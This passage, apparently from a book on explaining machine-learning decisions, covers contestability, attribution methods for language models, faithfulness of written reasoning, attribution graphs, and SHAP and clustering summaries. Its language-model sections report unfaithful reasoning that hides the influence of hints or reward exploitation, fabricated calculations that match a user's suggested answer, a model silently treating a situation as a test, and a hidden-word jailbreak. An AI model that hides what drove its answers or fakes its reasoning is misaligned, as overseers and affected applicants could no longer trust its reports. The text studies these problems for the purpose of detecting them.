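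In other cases, a counterfactual helps someone decide what evidence to bring. A model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it wouldn't have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. From the counterfactual, he can see that his diagnosis is relevant evidence against the prediction. He needs to know a fair amount about diet and blood disorders to make the connection, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers to help.

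They also require less than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They distinguish evidence strong enough to reverse a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review, and they count a decision as contestable if the evidence is strong enough to start a review. By that standard, an error on a similar case could sometimes help someone contest a decision. If a debt one dollar lower would have led to approval, it seems reasonable for a person to look at the application again, even though the rejection may be right.

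### Evidence in court

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, likewise argues that an explanation without evidence gives people little basis for contesting a decision. He collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. People who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who had none succeeded in 1 of 11.

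The gap is too large to take at face value, and Stewart says it is almost certainly due to selection effects. People with strong cases are more likely to go to court and to obtain evidence. He also coded all the cases himself, and in borderline cases he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier when the case is strong. The figures therefore don't show how much other people would gain from access.

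Six cases against online platforms failed even though the plaintiffs had full access, because US law shields platforms from liability. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup by comparing results across many applicants to show that the company's hiring software filtered out older ones.

### Asking for a justification

Górski thinks the law should require a justification as well as a technical explanation. He argues that a court relying on an expert can't justify its judgment by saying only that the expert had decided. Likewise, a bank relying on a credit score should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because lenders can formally comply without telling customers anything they can use.

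Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate financial information. If the lender had to argue that a short credit history is relevant to repayment, our applicant could dispute that argument, which she can't do when the explanation is only "high debt and short history".

But a justification can be convincing without being true of the model. Górski separates how a decision comes about from how someone later defends it, and a lender could convincingly defend a rejection that its model made on other grounds. He suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. That would make persuasive justifications very easy to produce. The CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied"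 rules out a false justification only if an authority or a court compares the justification with the model.

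## Explaining one output of a language model

Suppose the lender replaces its three-feature model with a language model that reads the applicant's payslips, bank statement, credit report and covering letter. The model outputs, "I recommend declining this application because the applicant has high debt and a short credit history." This output includes an explanation, but a language model can produce plausible reasons that had no effect on its recommendation.

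### Which features, and which words of the reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The lender's reply therefore took about twenty runs, and each run has its own full trace.

The file has no ready-made list of features, so an analyst can treat each token, sentence or document as a feature. Deleting a passage can change the meaning of what remains, so removing a feature is not necessarily easier than in a table, even though a text can be shortened. If the covering letter reads "My loan was $40,000. I repaid it last year," deleting the second sentence makes the applicant appear to still owe the money.

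The analyst must also choose which words to explain. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of 0.5%. Deleting a passage might lower the reply's probability further without changing the recommendation, just by making "rejecting" more likely than "declining".

To explain one phrase, the analyst holds the earlier words fixed and looks at the probability of that phrase. For example, once "I recommend declining this application because the applicant has" is fixed, a passage that led to the refusal may have no further effect on the words "high debt". To learn why the model recommended a refusal, the analyst should explain the word "declining" instead.

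### Removing passages from the input

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem of tracing a generated statement to the parts of the input that led to it. Its method is close to LIME, with sentences as features. Each altered version of the input leaves out a random selection of sentences (about half on average), and all versions count equally in the fit. For each version, ContextCite takes the probability *p* that the model would produce the original statement and converts it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It then fits a weighted sum of the sentence features to these values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and uses each sentence's weight as its score.

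The penalty saves a lot of computation because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

The random selections help when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the bank statement and the credit report both show the applicant's high debt, and either is enough to make the model write "declining":

| Documents left in | Probability of "declining" | Log-odds | Fitted weighted sum |
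|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 98% | +4 | +6 |
| Bank statement only | 98% | +4 | +2 |
| Credit report only | 98% | +4 | +2 |
| Neither | 2% | −4 | −2 |

Leave-one-out, which deletes one document at a time, gives both documents a score of zero. It fails in the same way as the one-change-at-a-time test did for the man with none of the three advantages. ContextCite also tries versions with both documents removed. If we ignore the penalty, it gives each document a score of 4. Its weighted sum is wrong in every row, but it identifies both documents.

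Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models that answered questions and summarized news. Using 32 altered versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included leave-one-out, gradients and the model's attention weights (numbers that control how much each token draws on the others). It also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

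A high ContextCite score means that a passage led to the statement, whether or not the passage supports it. If the model misread a line of the credit report, a search for supporting evidence might find nothing, but ContextCite should point to the misread line.

Language models can also draw on what they learned in training, which deleting parts of the input does not remove. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models further on cybersecurity documents, then gave them passages from those documents along with unfamiliar ones. They compared how four removal-based methods ranked the passages before and after the extra training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When they adapted the methods to tell familiar passages from unfamiliar ones, the best result was 52%, against 50% for guessing.

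Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful, which seems too harsh. If removing a passage doesn't change the answer, the answer didn't depend on that passage, so a low score is correct. But low scores don't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one that repeats what the model learned in training.

There may be a real difference between answers that come from the supplied text and answers that come from training, even when either source would have been enough. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, to detect which source an answer came from. When either would have been enough, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. If those attributions are correct, the passage is like Suzy's rock, which broke the bottle although Billy's would have broken it anyway. Deleting the passage can't reveal this, because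 the model would still give the same answer from training.

Leave-one-out is also slow, since a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error ε in roughly √log(1/ε)/ε runs, whatever the length of the prompt. For an error of 0.01, that is about 215 runs, times a constant. Each run takes more computation than usual and needs access to the model's internals. The error guarantee, which earlier shortcuts lacked, assumes that the joint effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups get larger. Even exact leave-one-out values would be zero for both documents in the example above.

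Outsiders may not have access to the probabilities these methods need. One workaround is to explain a closed model by running the tests on an open one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models on yes/no questions about short passages and found less agreement on which sentences mattered than on the answers. Median agreement was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. As with the tabular models Thackshanaramana compared, the same answer can have different explanations in different models.

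In long conversations, a model may base an answer on a passage it wrote earlier. *Tokengeist* (2026) therefore traces the answer to that passage, then the passage to its own sources, and so on. With ContextCite scores on one model, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

### Written reasoning as a trace

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For the loan, a model might write that the debt is high, the history is short, and the rule requires one of them to be better, so the loan should be declined. This looks very much like the three-step trace of the original loan model.

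A step in a model's written reasoning can be a cause of its answer, because the model takes the reasoning as input when it produces the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the step. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. The written reasoning is still not a full trace of the model's computation, because the model needed a separate computation, with billions of multiplications, to produce each token of it.

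A model's reasoning can also leave out something that affected its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an opinion about the answer or information obtained improperly. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

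These percentages cover only answers that the hint changed. *CRoS* (2026) describes one careful way to identify them. Researchers start with questions that the model gets right, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If 200 of 1,000 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the score is 25%.

Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hints on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that relied on an earlier answer least often, at 35.5%. These results depend on how the responses are judged, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

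The final answer, which users see, discloses a hint's influence less often than the reasoning does. In Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 10,506 answers matched a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. These figures are rough because the study searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear without any admission of influence. It also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without it.

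Zhou, Sang and colleagues' *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) avoided the second problem. They asked eleven leading models to end each answer by naming any supplied information the answer relied on. To check whether a user's suggestion had influenced an answer, they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the suggested answer came back at most once, and as not influential if it came back at least three times. They excluded cases where it came back twice.

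Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Both kinds of error matter because a test that counted only missing credits would give a perfect score to a model that always credited the user.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own answers, with the final statement corrected to match the removal test. One model's average accuracy over influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49% to 86%. Training a model to report the influence in its reasoning gave 74% accuracy in the reasoning but only 50%, the same as guessing, in the final answer. A model trained on corrected statements learns to predict the result of a removal test, so even these statements aren't traces. Correct predictions may be enough for an applicant,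 but the predictions were still wrong about one time in six, and training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information.

### Tracing one word through the network

Researchers can examine a model's computation instead of asking the model for its reasons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model's internal activity led to one output token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

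One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Deleting words from the input could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not whether the model first identified the state as Texas or used a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million components that tend to respond to one recognizable thing each, such as Texas. They call these components "features", but they are internal features, not input variables. The graph is then made in several steps:

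1. Run the prompt and record which internal features are active.
2. Add "error nodes" for the differences between the replacement and the original, so that the two match on this prompt.
3. Copy the original model's attention patterns and treat them as fixed.
4. Compute how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute little.
6. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

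For the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas". "Texas" and "capital" then both promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing intermediate steps in the original model while keeping the prompt the same. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". We can do the same to the loan model by overwriting one step of its trace. If we change the answer to "is debt low or the history long?" from no to yes, the applicant gets her loan, even though her debt and history haven't changed.

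Attribution graphs can also expose false written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, though the real value is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians). According to the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. In a second problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it did calculate the root, and it got the right value whatever answer they suggested.

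### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph is a selection of influential items, which include internal steps and connections as well as parts of the input. Even before pruning, it is an incomplete trace of the original model's computation. The error nodes make the totals match, but nobody can interpret them. Some indirect effects in the graph may not exist in the original model. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model drew on one part of the prompt rather than another. In the cosine example, it shows how the model used the suggested answer but not why.

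Like "high debt and short history", the graph is a selection, and it can still be an explanation if the selection is right. The experiments on the Dallas prompt are good evidence that the groups in the graph made a difference, but weaker evidence that the discarded parts didn't, because pruning removes small contributions one by one, and many small contributions can add up. A stricter test, like the one Sullivan adapted from Strevens, would remove everything the graph omits and check whether the model still outputs "Austin".

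The graph is also poor at explaining why something didn't happen. In another example, the user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to give instructions before it refused. The graph for those first words shows what produced them, but not why the model didn't refuse at once. It contains only active features, and the refusal features were barely active, so the researchers had to look for those separately. When they strengthened a "make a bomb" feature at the right point, the model could refuse immediately.

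Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgment, not a measured success rate, and they published only examples that worked. Even in those, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. When the method works, a trained person needs one or two hours to understand a typical graph, and each graph explains one token. Explaining a single token in each of the lender's ten thousand rejections would take at least ten thousand hours.

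### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

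One reason for the hurry is that written reasoning may be getting less useful as a record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a model reaches a decision without writing down how, testing its written reasoning won't show how it decided.

Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two copies of the language model. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description in words. The other receives only the description and is used to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

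The researchers used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output didn't mention this. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "good weather" stands for high debt. They would still reconstruct the numbers correctly, but the description would mislead a human reader.

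Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. It averages gradients over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise. Their improved version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps that a model used, though they call this result preliminary.

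A correct translation still might not explain the output. The descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the text. If a description of the lender's model included "the applicant is a woman", it would show that the information was present, but not that it affected the recommendation. To find out, someone would have to change that part of the activity, or change the file, and see whether the model still wrote "declining".

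Anthropic already bases some of its model monitors on tools of this kind. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

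## Explaining a group by collecting the explanations of its members

Software using a method such as SHAP can explain each of ten thousand loan rejections overnight. An auditor won't read all the explanations, so she needs a summary, and the right one depends on what she wants to know about the group.

### Three questions about a group

The loan model rejects three of the four types of applicant with a short credit history, but only two of the four with a long one. An auditor could ask three different things about the people with a short history:

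- Why did the model reject each of the ones it rejected? Two of the three types lack a steady income, which was enough by itself. The third is our applicant, whose high debt and short history were enough together.
- Why is their rejection rate 3/4? Someone with a short history needs both a steady income and low debt to get a loan, and only a quarter of them have both.
- Why is their rate higher than the 1/2 for people with a long history? A long history makes up for high debt if the applicant has a steady income.

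A correct answer to one of these questions can be wrong for another. Credit history explains the difference between the two rates. But it did not change the outcome for the applicant with low debt, a short history and no steady income, because the model would have rejected her even with a long history.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagined a classroom that admits only children who read well. The admission test explains why everyone in the room reads well, but not why any particular child does. We would need to know about the child's parents, teachers and practice to explain that. Sober thought natural selection can likewise explain why a population consists of animals with some useful trait, but not why any one of those animals has it.

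An auditor's file of rejections is like the classroom. It contains only rejections because she selected only rejections, but her selection doesn't explain why the model rejected any of the applicants.

Karen Neander objected that natural selection does more than sort variants, because it is cumulative. When selection makes one useful variant common, the next useful mutation is more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. Selection therefore helps produce the combination, and so helps explain why later animals have it.

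Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, sets out Sober's answer. Suppose selection favours one parent, which has offspring with trait *b*. If selection had favoured a different parent, different offspring with trait *B* would have existed. In Sober's view, selection explains why the first offspring exist instead of the second, but not why the first have *b* instead of *B*. Critics have treated the assumption that the two sets of offspring are different individuals as a weakness in Sober's position. Helgeson replies that these critics need an assumption too, because they have to say what would make the offspring the same individuals in both cases.

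This difficulty rarely arises with loan applicants. Suppose a lender refused everyone in a neighbourhood for years, which left the residents with short credit histories, and its model now rejects them for that reason. We can ask what the model would have returned for one resident if the lender had approved her ten years ago, and she is clearly the same person in both cases. The past refusals changed the residents' circumstances, so those refusals help explain each rejection as well as the group's rejection rate. Selecting files for an audit doesn't change any applicant, so it explains only which files the audit contains.

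### Averages and lists

The usual summary of many attributions is an average. These are the Shapley values of all five rejected types, measured against the whole population:

| Rejected applicant | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, high debt, short history | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |
| No steady income, low debt, long history | −11/24 | +1/24 | +1/24 |
| No steady income, low debt, short history | −10/24 | +2/24 | −1/24 |
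| No steady income, high debt, long history | −10/24 | −1/24 | +2/24 |
| No steady income, high debt, short history | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 |
| Mean | −31/120 | −7/120 | −7/120 |
| Mean of absolute values | 41/120 | 13/120 | 13/120 |

Income has the largest mean share in the rejections, more than four times that of either other feature, but our applicant's income counted in her favour. If the lender told her that people like her are mostly rejected because of their income, it would be reporting the average correctly but giving her the wrong reason for her own rejection.

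The means add up to −3/8, which is the group's average output, 0, minus the approval rate of the whole population, 3/8. They therefore divide up the difference between the group's average and the population's, even though the software computed them from explanations of individuals.

Positive and negative shares can also cancel. In a group made up of our applicant and the man with none of the three advantages, the shares for income are +5/24 and −5/24, so the mean is zero, although the man's lack of a steady income was enough to get him rejected. Over all eight types, approved and rejected, the mean is zero for every feature, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the model uses none of them.

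Averaging the absolute values prevents this, so most people who summarise SHAP values do it. But the absolute means no longer add up to the difference from the baseline, and they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt, or how unevenly it mattered. For example, more than half of the total for debt comes from our applicant alone, and debt hardly affected the shares of the other four.

Listing the sufficient reasons keeps all of this information. Four of the five types have "no steady income", two have "high debt and short history", and the man with no advantages has both. The auditor can see the two separate grounds for rejection and how many types each one covers. But she needs software that returns every sufficient reason. If it stops at the first one it finds, the man is counted under only one of his two reasons, and the totals are either four and one or three and two, depending on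 the order in which the software checks the features.

Listing the explanations works for the loan model because ten thousand rejections would have at most five distinct explanations among them. If a model had hundreds of numerical features, ten thousand outputs might each have a different explanation.

Attributions can change a lot after tiny changes to the input, and averaging over similar cases could cancel some of this noise (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *CohEx*). That is a reason to average over people whose outputs have similar explanations, but the explanations for the five rejected types aren't similar.

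### Choosing a few cases to read

When LIME's developers introduced the method in 2016, they also proposed a way to choose which explanations a person should read. The user decides how many cases she has time to read. The software calculates each feature's importance as the square root of its total absolute weight across all the explanations. It then picks cases one at a time, choosing the case whose explanation adds the most total importance from features not yet covered.

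We can try this on the five rejected types, using LIME's narrowest fit, which measures the effect of changing one feature:

| Rejected applicant | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, high debt, short history | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No steady income, and at least one other advantage (three types) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Income has an importance of √3 (about 1.7), and debt and history each have an importance of 1. The software picks our applicant first, because her explanation covers debt and history, whose importances add up to 2. Next it picks one of the three people for whom income alone made the difference. Those two cases cover every feature, so a third would add no new feature.

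This is a much better summary than the average, because its two cases show both grounds for rejection. It doesn't show how common each ground is, so a reader might think they were equally common. The method would also never pick the man with no advantages, because his weights are all zero, and an auditor would probably want to know that such people exist.

The rule also counts a feature as covered once it appears in one chosen explanation, even if it has the opposite effect on someone else's score. Suppose a long employment record raises most people's scores but lowers the scores of people close to retirement. Once the software has picked a case of the first kind, the rule doesn't favor adding one of the second.

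### Clustering the explanations

Another approach is to sort the explanations into groups of similar ones and summarise each group. The Shapley values of the five rejected types fall naturally into two clusters, our applicant by herself and the four types without a steady income. The mean for those four is −3/8 for income and zero for debt and history. That is a fair summary of three of them, but it is incomplete for the man with no advantages, whose high debt and short history were also enough for rejection. He gets his own cluster only if we ask for three clusters.

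Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used clustering to find out whether image classifiers relied on irrelevant cues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The researchers compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They measured average precision, which is how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. For horses, the two classifiers scored almost the same, 81.6% and 80.5%.

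To explain each output, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for "horse" and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the amount that unit *j* has received, and zᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. The amounts that reach the pixels add up to the original score, and a heatmap shows where they are largest.

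The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming the photograph's source. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

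They found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, but doing this for every class takes a great deal of work. So they developed a method called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link heatmaps that resemble each other, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links to judge how many groups there are. If the heatmaps formed *k* groups with no links between them, exactly *k* eigenvalues would be zero, so a big jump after the first *k* suggests *k* clusters.
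5. Have a person look at each cluster and decide what it has in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier and horses, this produced four clusters. The heatmaps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The heatmaps in the other two highlighted the source tag, one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. The method compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, so it can split one cue into two clusters if the cue appears in different places.

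Clustering also revealed that the neural network used the padding added to the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the border pixels, which in aeroplane pictures were mostly plain blue sky. When they later changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

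An average heatmap would have been less useful, because averaging blurs any cue whose position varies between pictures. For ships, individual heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but their average highlights only the middle of the picture. Averaging does keep a cue that is always in the same place, and the average heatmap for horses did show the corner with the source tag.

The clusters only suggested what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag and changed the filling, which established that these cues affected the output.

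### When the misleading cases are rare

Reading a sample of heatmaps can't show that a model doesn't rely on spurious cues, such as a tag in the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model that relies on a tag can still have sensible heatmaps for pictures without one. If 1% of pictures contain the cue, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time.

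Delzer and Bender tested whether clustering does better under difficult but realistic conditions. They wanted to sort training pictures by whether each contained an irrelevant cue, so that they could correct the model. For most of their datasets, they used only 800 training pictures and made the cue match the correct answer almost perfectly. In one dataset, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and other faces had a faint one. Only eight training pictures showed a smiling face with a faint watermark. Networks trained on data like this looked accurate on validation pictures with the same bias. But when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, several of them got fewer than 10% of new pictures right.

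Clustering worked poorly on groups this small and on complicated cues. A watermark is always in the same corner, but when the cue was a person's gender, the network could pick it up from beards, make-up, hairstyles and the shape of the chin, and the heatmaps didn't separate cleanly. For some datasets, the researchers found usable clusters only after a lot of tuning. They doubt that anyone who didn't already know the cue could have got the same result.

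That is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for problems she doesn't know about. If a lender's model wrongly rejects eight people out of 800 for an unusual reason, their explanations may well end up in a larger cluster or look like noise. So although a suspicious cluster is good evidence that something needs checking, an auditor who finds none has only weak evidence that the model is free of problems.

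### How outsiders affect a group's explanation

Meng and colleagues call an explanation of a group of similar cases a "cohort explanation". They illustrate it with an invented model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the fraction of relatives who have it. They count a feature as more important if a smaller change in it would reverse the prediction. Overall, age is more important than the fraction of affected relatives. But both features are important for young patients with many affected relatives, only age is important for young or middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, and neither is important for older patients.

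They object to averaging or clustering the members' attributions directly, because SHAP and LIME also depend on the model's outputs for people outside the group. Two models can therefore give the same output for every member and still have different average attributions.

The CohEx method therefore recomputes the explanations as it forms the groups. It starts with a rough division of the cases and explains each member using only its own group as the reference population. It then adjusts the groups so that members' explanations are as close as possible to their group's average, recomputes the explanations, and repeats until the result stops improving. It also penalizes having too many groups. The method gives a global explanation if all cases are in one group and local explanations if each case has its own group.

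If the four types without a steady income are the only reference population, every mixture of their feature values still lacks a steady income, so the model rejects all of them and every share is zero. In one sense that is correct, because no difference within this group changes the output. But an auditor who asks why the model rejected these people is comparing them with people who got loans, and the explanation includes "no steady income" only if some people in the comparison have a steady income.

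An explanation's dependence on people outside the group is a fault only for some questions. CohEx suits someone who wants to know which features matter within a group, but explaining why the group's outputs differ from other people's requires a baseline from outside it.

### Discarding features with a small average

Scientists often use SHAP to learn about their data. They train a model, average the absolute SHAP values over many cases and focus on the features with the highest averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) cite studies that used these averages to pick the top 20 of 48 medical measurements for predicting physiological age, and the top four of 32 factors in wastewater treatment. They asked whether a small average means the model can do without the feature.

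A model's output can depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every case in the data. In one example with two features, all the data lie on a ring. The model's output clearly changes with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, from debt and income. There are only four kinds of applicant, all equally common. The model also returns an output for combinations that never occur, shown here in brackets:

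| | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | (0) | 2/3 | (0) |
| Medium debt | 1/2 | (1/2) | 1/2 |
| High debt | (1) | 1/3 | (1) |

For real applicants, the estimate is 2/3 for low debt, 1/2 for medium debt and 1/3 for high debt, whatever their income. Yet SHAP gives debt a value of zero for an applicant with low debt and a medium income, because two effects cancel. If SHAP reveals her debt first, it combines low debt with incomes drawn from all applicants, half of which are medium. The average output is then 1/3, so her low debt seems to lower the estimate by 1/6 from the overall average of 1/2. If SHAP reveals her income first, the average stays at 1/2, and her low debt then raises it by 1/6 to 2/3.

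The same happens for the other three kinds of applicant. Debt gets an average of zero, and income gets all the credit. An analyst who discarded debt would lose the only feature the estimate depends on.

This happens because SHAP uses the outputs in brackets, although no such applicants exist. A company can exploit this weakness on purpose, but the problem can also arise without anyone being dishonest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples by dividing the feature values into a grid and having a computer choose the output in each cell. They made the feature's effect on the output as large as possible while requiring its SHAP values to be zero wherever there were data.

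### Shuffling the columns

Their repair is to compute the SHAP values over all the combinations that the method uses, including the ones that don't occur in the data. An analyst can do this without changing the SHAP software:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that each row combines values from different people.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the same rows as the reference population.
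3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

In the small example, shuffling adds low-income people with low debt, whose debt gets a value of −1/3, and those with high debt, whose debt gets +1/3. The average absolute value for debt rises from zero to 1/12.

With two features, it is easy to see why a feature can't hide from this version. Write *f*(debt, income) for the output and *r*(debt) for the average output when only debt is known. If debt's SHAP value is zero for every combination, then

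r(debt) + f(debt, income) = a quantity that depends only on income

for every combination too. Averaging both sides over income gives 2*r*(debt) on the left and a constant on the right, so *r* is the same for every level of debt. But then *f* can't depend on debt either. The argument fails for the original data because the equation holds only for the four real kinds of applicant, which isn't enough to take the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the general result for any number of features, which takes much more algebra.

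They also cover averages that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has *d* features, its output lies between 0 and 1, and some feature's average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled population is at most ε. Then there is a function *g* that doesn't use this feature and satisfies

average of (f − g)² over the shuffled population < d²ε

A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of SHAP explanations can be uninformative, but their proof concerns what a reader can exclude with certainty about particular cases, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

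The guarantee is useful only if ε is very small. A function that always returns 1/2 uses no features, and its average squared error is never more than 1/4. The theorem's bound improves on this only if d²ε is below 1/4. With 20 features, the average SHAP value would have to be below about 0.0006, and with 48 features, below about 0.0001. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

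The guarantee also applies to the shuffled population, not the real one. In the small example, half of the shuffled applicants have combinations of features that occur in real applicants. With dozens of related features, almost none of them might, and a function that is accurate on average over the shuffled applicants could still be badly wrong about real ones.

A large average also doesn't show that real cases depend on the feature. After shuffling, income gets the same average as debt, 1/12, although no real applicant's estimate depends on income once we know their debt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to choose features than SHAP. Their result is for the many people who already use SHAP for this, and shuffling the columns is almost no extra work for them.

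## Explaining a group as a unit

The other route Molnar describes is to treat the group as if it were the whole dataset and apply global methods to it. The auditor then has no individual explanations to average or cluster. But these methods have trouble with a file of rejections, because every output in it is the same.

### Rejected rather than whom?

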